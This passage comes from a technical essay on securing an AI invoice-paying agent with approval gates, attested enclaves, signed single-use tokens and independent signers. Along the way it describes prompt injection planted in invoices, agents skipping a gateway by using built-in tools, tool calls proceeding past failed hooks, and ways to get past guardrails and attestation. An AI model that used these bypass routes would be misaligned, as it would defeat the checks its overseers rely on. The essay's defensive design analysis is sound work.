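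The gate could also issue short-lived permissions in advance, which remain valid if it goes down. Cloudflare's login service worked roughly this way in November 2025, when it refused new logins but let existing sessions continue. However, a permission can outlast the reason for granting it. For the invoice agent, the gate might approve up to $2,000 in payments to existing suppliers over the next 10 minutes. The bank interface would then have to track the running total, since the gate could not. A thief who obtained the permission could misdirect up to $2,000 among those suppliers.

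The agent could also switch to read-only work. It would keep opening invoices, matching them to purchase orders and preparing payments, but it wouldn't send any payments. This only works if its read access uses a separate credential that can't move money. Holding payments also creates a backlog. When Cloudflare's systems came back in November, a surge of waiting login attempts overloaded its customer dashboard again. The gate should therefore process the queue at a limited rate. It should also check each payment afresh, because suppliers and account details may have changed.

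For work that is dangerous to leave half done, the company can plan a safe place to stop. In the database example, the agent could copy all the records while the old database stays in use, then switch over in a single step. If the gate fails during the copy, the invoice software still works. The gate can also approve the reversal steps before the task starts, so the agent can undo its work during an outage. This takes more planning and storage, and an attacker might cause an outage to trigger the reversal. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed.

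Finally, people can override the gate in an emergency. For a payment, two employees might each have to approve the exact account and amount, with the approval expiring after an hour. Requiring two people prevents someone with one stolen password from approving the payment alone, but it slows the response at night. The approval expires automatically because temporary workarounds tend to stay in place. After the November outage, one security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security urged companies to ask whether their emergency changes had become permanent.

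An override must also work when the systems around it fail. In *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare admits that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during both outages. It later built backup access for 18 key services and practiced using it with more than 200 people.

Attackers could exploit the override by disabling the gate and then phoning the finance team about an urgent invoice. The two approvers should therefore check the account number against the company's own supplier records, as the gate would have done, and the agent should not be able to start an override itself.

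## Keeping the keys inside an attested enclave

Whoever controls the signing key controls the payments, so one proposal puts the gate and the key in the same enclave. Neither the agent nor the server's administrators could read the key or change the gate's check, and the hardware would attest to which program is running. Vendors often call an enclave, or a whole virtual machine with similar protection, a trusted execution environment (TEE).

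Turnkey, which manages keys for cryptocurrency wallets, sells a service of this kind. It keeps customers' keys, checks their policies and produces signatures inside enclaves rented from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Customers can limit what an agent may sign by asset, recipient or amount. An article on AWS's Web3 blog, co-written by Turnkey's chief technology officer, claims that even a fully compromised agent could not move funds outside those limits. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, describes a similar design for agents, in which only the enclave may decrypt keys and apply policy. Both companies describe protection against a compromised agent, not a compromised gate.

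This design has three advantages for the invoice company. The bank has to trust only one program and the platform under it, not the rest of the server's software. The gate signs in its own memory, so it doesn't make a network call to a signer that might time out and force a refusal. The bank can check which program approved a payment without relying on the company's word.

The trusted part is not always small, though. Turnkey divides the work among five kinds of enclave program, and a research system described below puts a Linux kernel, Python and Node.js into its enclave. Anderson's requirement that people can analyse and test the monitor completely would apply to all of that code.

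### Attestation step by step

Suppose the bank wants proof that the approved gate examined a $4,000 payment. Call the payment request x and the gate's result r. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Measure the program.** As the gate loads into the enclave, the platform computes a hash of it, m = Hash(program). This hash is the measurement.
2. **Commit to the input and output.** After deciding, the gate computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the result to this request.
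3. **Sign.** The platform puts m and d in an attestation document and signs it with a key that the gate's operator cannot reach.
4. **Verify the certificate chain.** The bank checks the signature, then follows a series of certificates from the signing key up to the platform's root certificate. For AWS's Nitro Enclaves, the root belongs to Amazon.
5. **Compare the values.** The bank checks that m matches the measurement of the approved gate. It also recomputes d from the request and result it received.

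The comparison in the last step is essential because a valid signature shows only that a genuine enclave ran some program. An attacker could rent an enclave, load a gate that approves everything and obtain a valid signature. A bank that checked only the signature would also accept a document from a test enclave running in debug mode. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves* explains that a Nitro enclave in this mode signs a document in which the program measurements are all zeros.

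The bank also needs to know which measurement to expect. Turnkey builds its enclave software so that the same source code always produces the same binary. Anyone with the source can build the program, hash it and compare the result with the attestation. Without a reproducible build, the bank would have to trust the company to say which program a hash belongs to.

The commitment in step 2 is only as trustworthy as the code that computes it. If the gate hashed only the result, someone could reuse the document from a genuine approval with a different request.

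Instead of repeating all this for every invoice, the bank could check an attestation once, when the gate presents its public key, and then verify ordinary signatures from that key. This is faster, but the bank would be relying on the gate to keep the key inside the enclave from then on.

### Releasing a key to the expected program

A Nitro enclave has no permanent storage and loses its memory at every restart, so the gate has to fetch its signing key each time it starts. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can restrict the key's release to a program with the right measurement.

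The company stores the signing key encrypted, and only KMS can decrypt it. When the gate starts, it sends KMS the encrypted key and an attestation document containing the enclave's measurement and a public key. As AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes, KMS refuses to decrypt the key if there is no valid document or if the measurement differs from the one in the company's key policy. Otherwise, KMS decrypts the signing key and encrypts its reply with the enclave's public key, so the server that passes the reply along cannot read it.

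These conditions cover decryption and several operations that generate keys or random data, but not signing, so under this arrangement the gate holds the signing key itself.

The restriction is easy to undermine by accident. AWS warns that if a customer does not write a key policy, the default policy gives their account full access to the key, including decryption. An administrator with the right permissions could then decrypt the signing key without the enclave. Anyone who can edit the key policy can also replace the expected measurement with that of a gate that approves everything. The company cannot simply remove everyone's edit access, because every update to the gate changes its measurement and the policy must be edited to match.

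Turnkey splits a master secret among a group of operators, each of whom holds one share. Before submitting a share to a new enclave, each operator builds the software independently and compares its measurement with the attestation. The enclave can reconstruct the secret only after enough operators have submitted their shares, so no single engineer can start an altered version of the software with access to customers' keys.

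The measurement does not cover data that the gate reads after it starts. If the supplier list were part of the program, every new supplier would change the hash, so the company will probably keep the list in a database. Attestation would not reveal an account that an attacker had added there. Turnkey uses a separate enclave to authenticate customers' data, and its proof of each policy decision includes a hash of that data.

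The gate loses everything in memory when it restarts, so it has to read the list of paid invoices from outside the enclave. An attacker who controls the database could supply yesterday's copy, which still has a valid signature, and the gate might pay an invoice twice. The gate could detect the old copy by checking it against a version number that the attacker cannot roll back.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

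Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tried attestation on a working agent. They were concerned about developers who falsely claim to be running a guardrail, which is a check on an agent's actions or answers. The project's web page, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the example of a fictional investment assistant that advertises fact-checked answers, though its developer has secretly switched off the fact-checking and told the assistant to promote the developer's own stock.

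Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in a wrapper program inside a Nitro enclave. The platform measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, so the wrapper can apply the guardrail to every input, tool call and output. Users receive the answer with an attestation, which they can verify offline without seeing the developer's prompts.

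They used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. One guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that labels content safe or unsafe, and the other was Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. The verification steps caught every simulated act of tampering:

- Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong measurement in 10 out of 10 trials.
- Changing a byte of the attestation document invalidated its signature in 100 out of 100 trials.
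- Changing the agent's response produced the wrong hash in 100 out of 100 trials.

These results confirm that the hashes and signatures work as designed. None of the trials attacked the enclave or exploited a flaw in the running wrapper.

The enclave made each stage about 25% to 38% slower:

| Task | Inside the enclave | Outside | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
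| Agent's response, safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Agent's response, factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Creating an attestation took about another 98 ms, and verifying it took 5 ms. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 for a month of continuous running, compared with $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month, for a small server without an enclave. It cost 18.5 times as much mainly because the whole program and its operating system must fit in the enclave's memory. Neither the delay nor the cost would matter much to a company paying supplier invoices.

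The guardrail's accuracy is a bigger problem. On unsafe content, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the items it flagged were really unsafe. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe items. The usual combined score is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.56

The guardrail missed 46% of the unsafe content, and each miss could have come with a valid attestation. Jin and colleagues warn that proof that the guardrail ran is not proof of safety. Their system requires the guardrail's code to be public, which lets a malicious developer search for prompts that get past it.

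Llama Guard did not run inside the enclave either. The wrapper called it through an outside service, so the attestation covered the code that made the call but not the service that answered, and users had to decide whether to trust that service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of enclaves for AI agents, likewise places external tools outside the trusted boundary. The invoice gate would depend on an outside service in the same way if it asked another company to score each payment for fraud.

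### When the approved program has a flaw

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the approved program contains a backdoor, the attestation will correctly report that program's hash, so someone still has to determine whether the program is safe.

An ordinary programming error can let an attacker take control of the gate even inside an attested enclave. Suppose the gate mishandles an unusually long field in a payment request. An attacker plants text in an invoice that leads the agent to send such a request, and the error lets the attacker's instructions run inside the gate. The attestation measurement still matches because the platform took it when the gate loaded. Memory encryption doesn't help because the attacker's instructions now run as part of the program that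 the enclave protects.

An attacker who controls the gate can use any key it holds to approve payments to their own account. If they can copy the key out, they can keep approving payments from another computer after the company repairs the gate, until the bank stops accepting that key. Keeping the key in a signer outside the enclave would prevent the copying, but a signer that signs on request would still approve the attacker's payments while they controlled the gate.

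Some platforms also measure components that load after the initial program. Intel's TDX, which protects virtual machines, has registers for these later measurements. They can reveal a new component, but an attacker can misuse code already in memory without loading one.

Jin and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their design, where the developer's agent runs in the same enclave as the guardrail. A flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run commands there and bypass the check. They suggest allowing developers to supply only prompts, not executable code. The invoice company can go further and keep the agent out of the gate's enclave.

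Turnkey reduces the danger by separating the programs. Its parser, which interprets unsigned transactions, runs in a different enclave from the signer, so a flaw in the parser does not directly expose the keys. But the signer accepts decisions signed by the policy engine, so an attacker who controlled the policy engine could probably still obtain signatures. The separation also removes some of the simplicity that made a single enclave attractive.

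An enclave cannot guarantee that the gate stays available, either. Asad and colleagues explain that whoever controls the host machine can stop a protected virtual machine at any time. If the gate fails closed, that person can halt all payments without learning the key.

### The 2025 attacks on attestation

Attestation also depends on the platform's own signing keys staying secret. Three attacks published in late 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server could obtain such keys or forge attestations.

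In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham, needed hardware that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that they extracted the SGX key that gives a server's attestations their authority, and that they forged attestation reports on AMD systems with up-to-date firmware.

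The third attack, TEE.fail, extended the WireTap work to newer servers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that it could extract keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. An outside thief would find it difficult to get both, but the server's owner already has them.

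The attacker could extract an attestation key from their own server, without touching the invoice company's, and use it to sign a document stating that the approved gate is running there while running something else. A key service that accepted any genuine chip would then encrypt the company's payment key to the attacker. This undermines the claim that strangers can verify the gate from its attestation alone.

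The three attacks targeted chipmakers' technologies. Turnkey uses Nitro attestations, which depend on AWS's own system. Jin and colleagues use them too, and state that they trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the keys.

### The vendors' replies and later defences

Intel responded to the first two attacks by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed to an integrity mode on some newer processors that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position after the third attack, which also affected those newer processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and says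 AMD plans no mitigations.

Vendors had stated this limit before the attacks, and Asad and colleagues argue that the results confirm the vendors set it correctly. But buyers may have heard otherwise. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a reference page from the US research organisation RAND, repeats a custody company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The 2025 results contradict that claim for the Intel and AMD systems tested.

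The limit is also awkward for customers because, in a typical cloud, the company that could tamper with the server's software owns the building too. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against this company as the operator of the software, but relies on it not to attack the hardware. For supplier payments, that reliance may be reasonable if a large cloud provider hosts the gate. If the invoice company runs the gate in its own server room, the bank gets much weaker protection against the company's own staff.

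The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel advised keeping servers in physically secure places. An ordinary attestation does not show whether anyone has followed this advice. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out that an attestation identifies the code and the type of processor, but not where the processor is. They propose linking it to evidence from a separate security chip that has a certificate from the cloud provider.

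Nearly a year after the attacks, Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. In his design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The bank checks the ordinary attestation first, then confirms that the organisation has certified the processor. An attestation from the attacker's own server fails the second check even if the attacker has stolen that server's key. The extra check took about 5 ms on Intel systems. Sakurai works for the company that developed the tool, and he tested the Arm version only in an emulator because no production hardware was available.

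Other schemes have the same aim:

- AMD can issue attestation keys that identify a particular cloud provider, but it appears to reserve them for cloud providers.
- Intel now offers Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a server's owner signs a statement about that machine. They cover only Intel's technologies.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their verified locations. New entries need a majority vote and costly checks, such as a visit by members.

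All of these schemes make the bank rely less on the chipmaker and more on whoever guards the building. The threat model for Sakurai's design explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Because the attack needs only software, physical security would not have stopped it. According to Asad and colleagues, an attacker with the secret can forge attestation reports on those processors. The paper demonstrates the attack only on Milan. A certificate of ownership would still match a Milan server whose secret had leaked, so the bank should reject attestations from that generation even if the server is in a well-guarded data centre.

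## Keeping signing authority outside the gate

The opposing design starts from the kind of flaw described above, where an overlong field in a payment request lets an attacker take over an attested gate. Anyone who can email the company an invoice can influence the requests that reach the gate, so of the components that guard the money, the gate is the one an attacker is most likely to take over. On this view, the gate should hold nothing that an attacker can still use after the company has removed them. It can hold a token for one $4,000 payment that expires in two minutes, but not a bank password or a signing key.

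The argument for keeping signing keys outside the gate rests on the gate's exposure, not on a count of gates that attackers have taken over. There is more evidence about long-lived credentials on exposed machines. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole tokens for publishing software and used them to insert itself into packages that its victims maintained. Those tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine, so cleaning the infected computer would not have disabled them. Cleaning a compromised gate would likewise not disable a key that had been copied from it.

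### The approval token, field by field

If the key sits with a separate signer, the token has to state exactly what the signer approved. It needs six fields.

| Field | In the invoice example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the action | Hash of the account, amount, currency, invoice number and every other argument | Changing the payment after approval |
| Resource | The name of the bank interface | Using the token at a different bank |
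| Policy version | Version 41 of the payment rules | Using an approval after the company has withdrawn those rules |
| Single-use number | A random number | Presenting the same token twice |
| Expiry | Two minutes after signing | Saving tokens for later |
| Signature | Made with the signer's private key over the other five fields | Forging or editing a token |

The signer computes the token as follows:

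h = SHA-256(canonical(action))

body = (h, resource, policy version, number, expiry)

signature = Sign(private key, body)

Actions need a canonical form because software can write the same payment in many ways. If one program put the amount before the account and another put it after, the two versions would have different hashes. *Faramesh* (2026) makes the broader point that rules applied to an agent's raw output can give different answers for the same action, which also helps attackers evade them. Converting every action to one standard form first addresses both problems. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use a published standard for this and then apply SHA-256. They leave the agent's explanation of the action out of the hash.

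The hash should cover every argument, even those that seem unimportant. *Agenra* (2026) lets a reviewer approve sending one specific message to one specific recipient, once. If the operation or any of its arguments differ, the system refuses before checking its ordinary rules.

The token in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) also includes a hash of the facts behind the decision, and it can't be redeemed for the original action if those facts have since changed. For an invoice, this would catch a change to the supplier's account record. Checking the policy version would miss that change, because the rules stay the same.

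### What the resource checks

The bank interface receives a payment request and a token. It makes these checks before it moves any money:

```
function pay(request, token):
    if the signature does not match the signer's public key: refuse
    if token.resource is not this bank interface: refuse
    if token.expiry has passed: refuse
    if token.policy_version is no longer accepted: refuse
    if SHA256(canonical(request)) != token.action_hash: refuse

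    in one database transaction:
        if token.number is on the used list: refuse
        add token.number to the used list

    move the money
    on any error before this point: refuse
```

The bank must compute the hash from the request it is about to carry out. If it accepted a hash from the sender, the sender could attach the hash of an approved payment to a different payment.

Most of these checks need little outside information. *AgentCap* (2026) explains that a verifier can check a signed token without contacting its issuer, but needs current information to know whether the issuer has revoked the token or how much of a budget remains. Checking the policy version has a similar weakness, since *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) points out that a token and a locally stored policy can match even though both are out of date. The company therefore has to tell the bank promptly when it withdraws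 a policy version.

If the bank has two data centres, they need to share one list of used tokens. With separate lists, each could accept a copy of the same token, as Wang warns. Leong presented used tokens a second time and the check rejected all 452, but every attempt was immediate and ran in a single process, so the test didn't cover this case.

The bank marks the token as used before it moves the money. If it paid first and then crashed, it might accept the token again after restarting and pay the supplier twice. With the token marked first, a crash between the two steps leaves the supplier unpaid until the company finds out what happened and requests a new token.

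Even a perfect list stops only the reuse of an old token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes how someone can instead obtain a fresh token for an authorisation that has already led to an action. Suppose a retry makes the gate request a second token for the packaging supplier's invoice. The new token has a new number, so the bank would pay again. To prevent this, the signer or the bank also has to record which invoices it has already approved or paid.

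### Moving the fail-closed rule to the resource

With these checks in place, if the gate stops working or a bug makes the agent's software skip it, there is no token and the bank refuses the payment. The company no longer depends on the gate to fail closed in those cases. In the Claude Code session with 6,865 failed hook runs, the tool calls went ahead because no later step required proof that a hook had approved them.

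*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports a similar bypass in tests of an external gateway with two agent programs. If the programs' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. A bank that demands a token closes that route to the money. But a file on the agent's own machine usually has no service in front of it to demand one, so the company has to remove the built-in tools or put the agent in a restricted environment.

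The bank's refusal covers only a missing or invalid token. The gate still needs its own rules for what to do when facts are missing. The bank's check also has to fail closed, so the bank should refuse if it can't read its list of used tokens.

### Three arrangements for the keys

The arrangements differ in what the gate holds and in what someone else checks before the bank pays.

- The gate holds the resource's credential. It checks the payment and then sends it to the bank itself, using the company's bank password or access key. A gate that keeps the signing key in its own enclave is similar, because it also needs nobody else's agreement.
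- Signing on request. The gate holds no key. When it allows a payment, it sends the details to a signer, which signs whatever the gate submits. The signer might confirm that the request came from the gate and limit the number of signatures per hour, but it does not check whether the company owes the money.
- An independent signer. The gate sends the same details, and the signer compares them with facts that it did not get from the gate. If they disagree, it refuses.

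An attacker who takes over the gate can copy the credential if the gate holds it, or get signatures on demand if a separate signer signs whatever the gate requests. If the signer checks each payment again independently, the attacker can only propose payments. The bank can't tell the two kinds of signer apart, because the token looks the same. To find out which one the company uses, the bank has to ask or inspect the signer.

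### What an independent signer needs

For the $4,000 invoice, the signer should fetch the purchase order and the supplier's account number over its own connection, and keep its own list of the invoices it has already approved. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) sets a similar rule for a component that checks an agent's claims. The component looks up current facts on the server and never treats the model's account of the policy or the risk as authoritative. If an approval arrives later, it looks up the facts again. An independent signer should treat the gate's claims the same way.

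The gate should have read-only access to the records the signer checks, even if the signer reads them over a separate connection. Otherwise, an attacker could use the gate to create a false purchase order, and the signer would find that the payment matched it.

Some payments have no purchase order, and some are too large to approve automatically. The signer needs a person's approval for these, and a "yes" in a chat window is too vague. Kodathala and colleagues borrow a better model from European payment rules, which require the payer to see the payee and the amount and to enter a code specific to both. Changing either makes the code invalid.

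Their system does this with a passkey, a private key on the user's phone that normally replaces a password. Applied to the invoice, the procedure would be:

1. The signer puts the payment in canonical form and hashes it.
2. It shows an employee the payee, the amount and the other details on their phone.
3. If the employee agrees, the phone signs a challenge that includes the hash.
4. The signer checks this signature with the employee's public key and issues a token for that payment only.

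The passkey signs the challenge but does not display it, so the employee relies on what the web page shows. Kodathala and colleagues trust their gateway to draw that page. A company worried about a compromised gate should have the signer draw it instead. Otherwise, the gate could show a $4,000 payment to the packaging supplier while the phone signs the hash of a payment to the attacker.

Asking a person about every invoice would defeat the purpose of the agent. In Ganesan's design, a person uses a passkey to sign a "mandate", which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, and when the permission ends. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and checks the mandate before it signs anything. If the mandate marks an action as needing fresh approval, the authenticator asks the person again, and that approval covers only that one action.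 For example, a finance manager could sign a mandate for payments of up to $5,000 to existing suppliers this month, and the authenticator would ask about anything larger.

Ganesan's authenticator could serve as an independent signer behind the company's gate if it also checked purchase orders. But it has no full implementation or measurements yet. Designs with working code have tended to leave more authority in or near the gate.

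### Keeping keys from the agent but not from the gateway

aiAuthZ runs its gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. Each user message carries a code made with that user's secret key, and each tool call must refer to the latest message that passed verification. The gateway then checks whether that user may use the tool with those arguments. It can also store passwords and access keys for other services, and it adds them to a call only after allowing it.

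Kodathala first tested how well models refused attacks on their own. He gave 15 models eight scenarios and counted a scenario as failed if the model made the dangerous call in any of five runs. Among the 14 models that completed every scenario, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half the attacks. The remaining model completed four scenarios and refused the attack in one of them.

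With the gateway, none of the dangerous calls reached a tool. That result was close to guaranteed, because the gateway identified the caller as a non-owner and its policy reserved the necessary tools for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this and stresses that the outcome was the same for every model. A comparison on nine cases reconstructed from real agent incidents is a better test of the identity check. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed.

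He also ran the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, with two models and 20 attack pairs per condition. Neither model completed an attack even without the gateway, so there was little left to prevent. The gateway did block seven calls that the planted text had prompted, including two password changes. Kodathala credits the gateway's argument rules, chiefly a list of known payees, because the identity check could not stop planted text that arrived in the real user's session. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Yu and colleagues' gate had a similar problem with an unfamiliar account.

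The gateway's decision took at most 0.03 ms, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call. The 0.03 ms covers only the gateway's own work, so the network trip to a separate machine would add to it.

Where the secrets are kept matters more than these results when choosing between arrangements. aiAuthZ keeps the policy, the users' keys and the stored credentials on the gateway, and Kodathala says that a "fully compromised gateway host defeats the design." aiAuthZ protects against a compromised agent, but it is an example of a gate that holds the resource's credential.

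### Giving credentials only to the component that acts

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work further. A planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action. A gateway signs a decision to allow or deny it. An effector carries out allowed actions, and a recorder keeps a signed log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry.

Only the effector holds credentials that can change anything. Before it makes a change, it must send the recorder an event and wait for a signed acknowledgement. If those two rules hold and the recorder's key is safe, every change has a log entry. But if the planner also had the bank password, it could make a payment without going through the effector, and no check of the log alone would reveal it.

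They also prove a limit on an attacker's chance of producing a record that passes every check even though the system broke one of its guarantees. In simplified form:

chance ≤ (chance of breaking the signatures or hashes) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Good cryptography makes the part in brackets negligible. The other three terms depend on how the company runs the system:

- ε_tc is the chance that an action happens without a log entry, for example because someone leaked the effector's credential.
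- ε_dep is the chance that a step used some input that nobody declared, so that replaying the log gives a different result.
- ε_clock is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards, which could make an expired permission look valid.

Longer keys don't reduce any of these three terms. The effector's exclusive credential helps reduce the first, but only while it stays exclusive.

The proof also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's signing key. In this design the gateway signs its own decisions, so an attacker who controls the gateway can't log in to the bank but can sign approvals that the effector will accept. The separation protects the bank credential and the log better than it protects the decision.

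The prototype added about 2.7 ms per run, which lengthened a single 4.1 ms action by 65.9% and a 61.2 ms batch of 50 parallel actions by 4.4%. It rejected every altered log and every attempt to bypass the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang say these trials confirm that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. They work for the company that developed it, and they ran the prototype on a single machine.

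### A key that nobody can copy

A signer can keep its key in a hardware keystore, a chip or device that produces signatures but never releases the key. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) connected one to AI agents that sign documents and code. They argue that the hardware only prevents the key from being copied. It cannot distinguish a request the user intended from one caused by planted text, so an attacker can get the agent to use the key instead of stealing it.

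They therefore put several checks in front of the keystore. One is a quota, set at 15 signatures per session in their tests. Another requires the user or a trusted program to register the hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything. The agent has no access to the registration tool. If the agent later asks for a signature on a different document, the hashes don't match and the software refuses.

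The main test used attack text from AgentDojo on three models, with 144 trials without the full set of checks and another 144 with it. Attacks succeeded in 18.1% of the first group and in none of the second. Some baseline trials kept the keystore, emulated in software, and switched off only the other checks. In these trials, attempts to get a different document signed succeeded 22.2% of the time, which supports the claim that protecting the key is not enough. The zero follows from the design, since a different document has a different hash and there was no key file to steal.

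Users can't register a hash in advance if they don't yet know which documents will need signing, as when they ask an agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs it. The system then asks a person before each signature. It also uses a language model to judge whether a request fits the user's instructions, but the model blocked none of the 60 trials in which the user asked for `contract.txt` and the attacker substituted `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`. Sambrook and Sovio don't rely on this judge for their guarantee.

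They suggest that the same approach could work for payments if someone commits to the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice. The invoice company already does this whenever it writes a purchase order before the invoice arrives. An independent signer can check the payment against that purchase order, which the invoice could not have influenced.

In their system, though, the quota and the hash comparison run in the software in front of the keystore, not in the hardware. An attacker who took over that software could skip both checks and have the keystore sign any request, though they could not copy the key. To get an independent signer, the company would have to run those checks on a machine that the gate does not control.

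### Receipts made with a shared key

aiAuthZ issues a receipt for each message it accepts, in the form of a QR code that contains a message authentication code. Suppose the finance manager denies having approved a payment, and the company shows an auditor a receipt made with her key. The gateway also holds that key, so the auditor can't tell which of them made the receipt. Kodathala accepts this weakness in return for speed and simpler key management.

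A signature made with a private key on the manager's phone would be stronger evidence, because the gateway could not have created it. The later system by Kodathala and colleagues uses passkey signatures for this reason. A passkey signature still doesn't prove that the manager saw the right payment details, because that depends on whoever produced the approval page. It also doesn't prove that the bank moved the money. The company would need a receipt signed by the bank for that.

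In Kodathala's tests, an average of 94% of the QR codes on shared-key receipts still verified after handling such as compression, cropping and screenshots, while a public-key signature failed after any change to the image. The signature failed because it covered the bytes of the image file, whereas the shared-key authentication code was stored inside the QR code. A company could put a public-key signature inside the QR code instead, so that receipts survive the same handling without needing a shared key.

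### What the separation costs

Contacting a separate signer takes time. Wang measured this with 4,800 file uploads to Microsoft's Azure cloud. When the system requested approval at the last moment, 95% of approvals arrived within 25 ms with one worker and within 334 ms with 32 workers running at once. When it had obtained approval in advance, the final check took about 10 to 11 ms. The whole process took longer on average with advance approval, because the prepared uploads then waited in a queue. Wang works for the company that developed the system.

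Delays of this size don't matter for supplier payments, but waiting for a person's approval does. The company usually knows the account and the amount days before a payment is due, so it can ask for approval early. The signer can then recheck the records and issue the short-lived token just before payment.

Signing in hardware can be much slower than signing in software, and it can fail under load. In Sambrook and Sovio's tests, a signature took about 10 ms with a software keystore and 350 ms with a TPM, a security chip found in many computers. Adding the language-model judge brought both above one second. With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 signing calls failed because requests waited so long that sessions expired or ran out of quota. The company should test its signer under the load it expects in the busiest hour of the month.

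The signer is also another service that can fail. If the gate and the signer each fail independently 0.1% of the time, a task with 100 signed actions and no retries finishes about 82% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the gate alone. An independent signer needs its own connection to the purchase orders, and that connection can fail too. The company can limit the disruption by requiring signatures only for actions that change something, so the agent can keep reading and matching invoices while the signer is down.

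The last drawback is having to keep policy in two places. If the company raises its payment limit to $6,000 in the gate but leaves it at $5,000 in the signer, the signer will refuse legitimate payments, and staff will notice quickly. If someone lowers the limit in the gate but forgets the signer, nothing appears wrong until the gate fails to enforce the new limit. Ganesan's design repeats the checks deliberately. The authenticator checks the mandate before signing, and the service that receives the request checks it again.

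Copying all the gate's rules into the signer would make this problem worse, and if both ran the same code, one flaw could defeat both. The signer can check just a few rules that rarely change: the account belongs to the supplier, the amount matches the purchase order, and nobody has already approved the invoice. A program that small also comes closer to meeting Anderson's requirement that people can test it completely. The gate can keep the longer rules that change more often, such as which departments may order from which suppliers, but the signer will not catch a payment that breaks only those.

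## What a compromised gate can and cannot do

Suppose an attacker fully controls the gate, including its code, memory and network connections, but the signer, the bank interface and the party that keeps the log still work as designed. The harm the attacker can do to the invoice company depends mostly on whether they can steal a key, use one without stealing it, or do neither.

### Stealing a key and using it

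An attacker who steals a key can sign payments on their own computer until the bank stops accepting the key, and the company can't see the signing or slow it down.

If the key stays in a separate signer, the attacker has to ask for each signature. The signer can count the requests, record them and refuse any above a limit. Once the company cuts the gate off from the signer, the attacker gets no more signatures. Until then, any signature the attacker obtains is valid, and the bank can't tell it from one on an honest payment.

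The same distinction applies to an ordinary laptop. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* explains that someone who fully controls a Mac's operating system can't extract a key from its separate security processor, but can make the processor sign with it unless a prompt asks the user for consent.

Keeping the key outside the gate therefore limits how fast and for how long an attacker can act, but not the harm a single signature can do. To limit that harm, the signer has to check the payment itself.

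### Nine powers under three arrangements

| What the attacker might do | Gate holds the credential | Signing on request | Independent signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a forbidden action | Yes | Yes, within the signer's limits | Only if it breaks no rule that the signer checks |
| Change an action's arguments | Yes | Yes, before signing | Only arguments that the signer does not check |
| Replay an old approval | Yes, by sending the payment again | Yes, by requesting a new token | No |
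| Refuse or delay selectively | Yes | Yes | Yes |
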